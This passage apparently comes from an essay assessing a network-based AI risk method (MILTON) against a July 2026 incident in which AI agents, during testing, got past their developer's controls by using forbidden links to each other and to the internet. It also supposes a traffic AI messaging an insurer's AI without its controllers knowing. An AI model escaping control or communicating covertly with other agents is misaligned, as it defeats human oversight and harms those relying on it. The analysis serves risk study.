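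The difference in the first row matters more in practice. None of MILTON's five main tasks is testing, so an analyst who broke every link between them would still have examined only a system in operation. Testing can be more dangerous than normal use because testers may reduce safeguards to find out what a model can do. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the guardrails on its released products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, the same behaviour from these models would have been easier to detect after release than before it.

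Carden had pointed to this stage in 2023, but only in general terms. *AI 2027* was more specific, describing a fictional company that loses control of systems it uses internally. Of the imagined futures, it came closest to identifying where the danger would arise, although its Agent-4 was much more capable than the models of July 2026.

The incident also shows a kind of failure that the broken-links method misses, because the method considers only the loss of connections that should exist. In July, much of the harm came from connections that should not have existed, between agents that were supposed to work separately and between the test environment and the internet. An analyst could look for such cases by adding a forbidden link to the network and tracing its effects. For MILTON, the analyst might ask what would happen if the traffic AI could exchange messages with an insurer's AI without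 its controllers knowing.

### What one incident can show

The single case from July 2026 proves that an AI can get past its developer's controls in pursuit of a task, but it can't show how often this will happen or whether the other entries on a list of 363 risks are correct.

It is also weak evidence for the method that produced the list, because many people without the method had expected something similar. Suppose a good method has a 95% chance of listing "the AI escapes human control", and an ordinary brainstorm has an 80% chance. Someone who started with even odds on whether a method was any better than brainstorming should then move only to

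0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) = 54%.

A more specific prediction would count for more. Suppose a good method had a 20% chance of predicting that agents would escape during a test by using channels they were forbidden to use, while a brainstorm had a 2% chance. A correct prediction would raise the probability to

0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.02) = 91%.

These figures are invented, but they show why a precise list published in advance is a better test than a broad category matched to events afterwards.

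The mismatches need similar care. MILTON describes a road system in 2050, so an incident in a company's research environment in 2026 can't refute it. The incident can show that the researchers drew the boundary of their system too narrowly, which they could correct by adding the developer, its test environment and the other AI systems to the network. They could then publish the new list of risks before the next generation of models enters testing.
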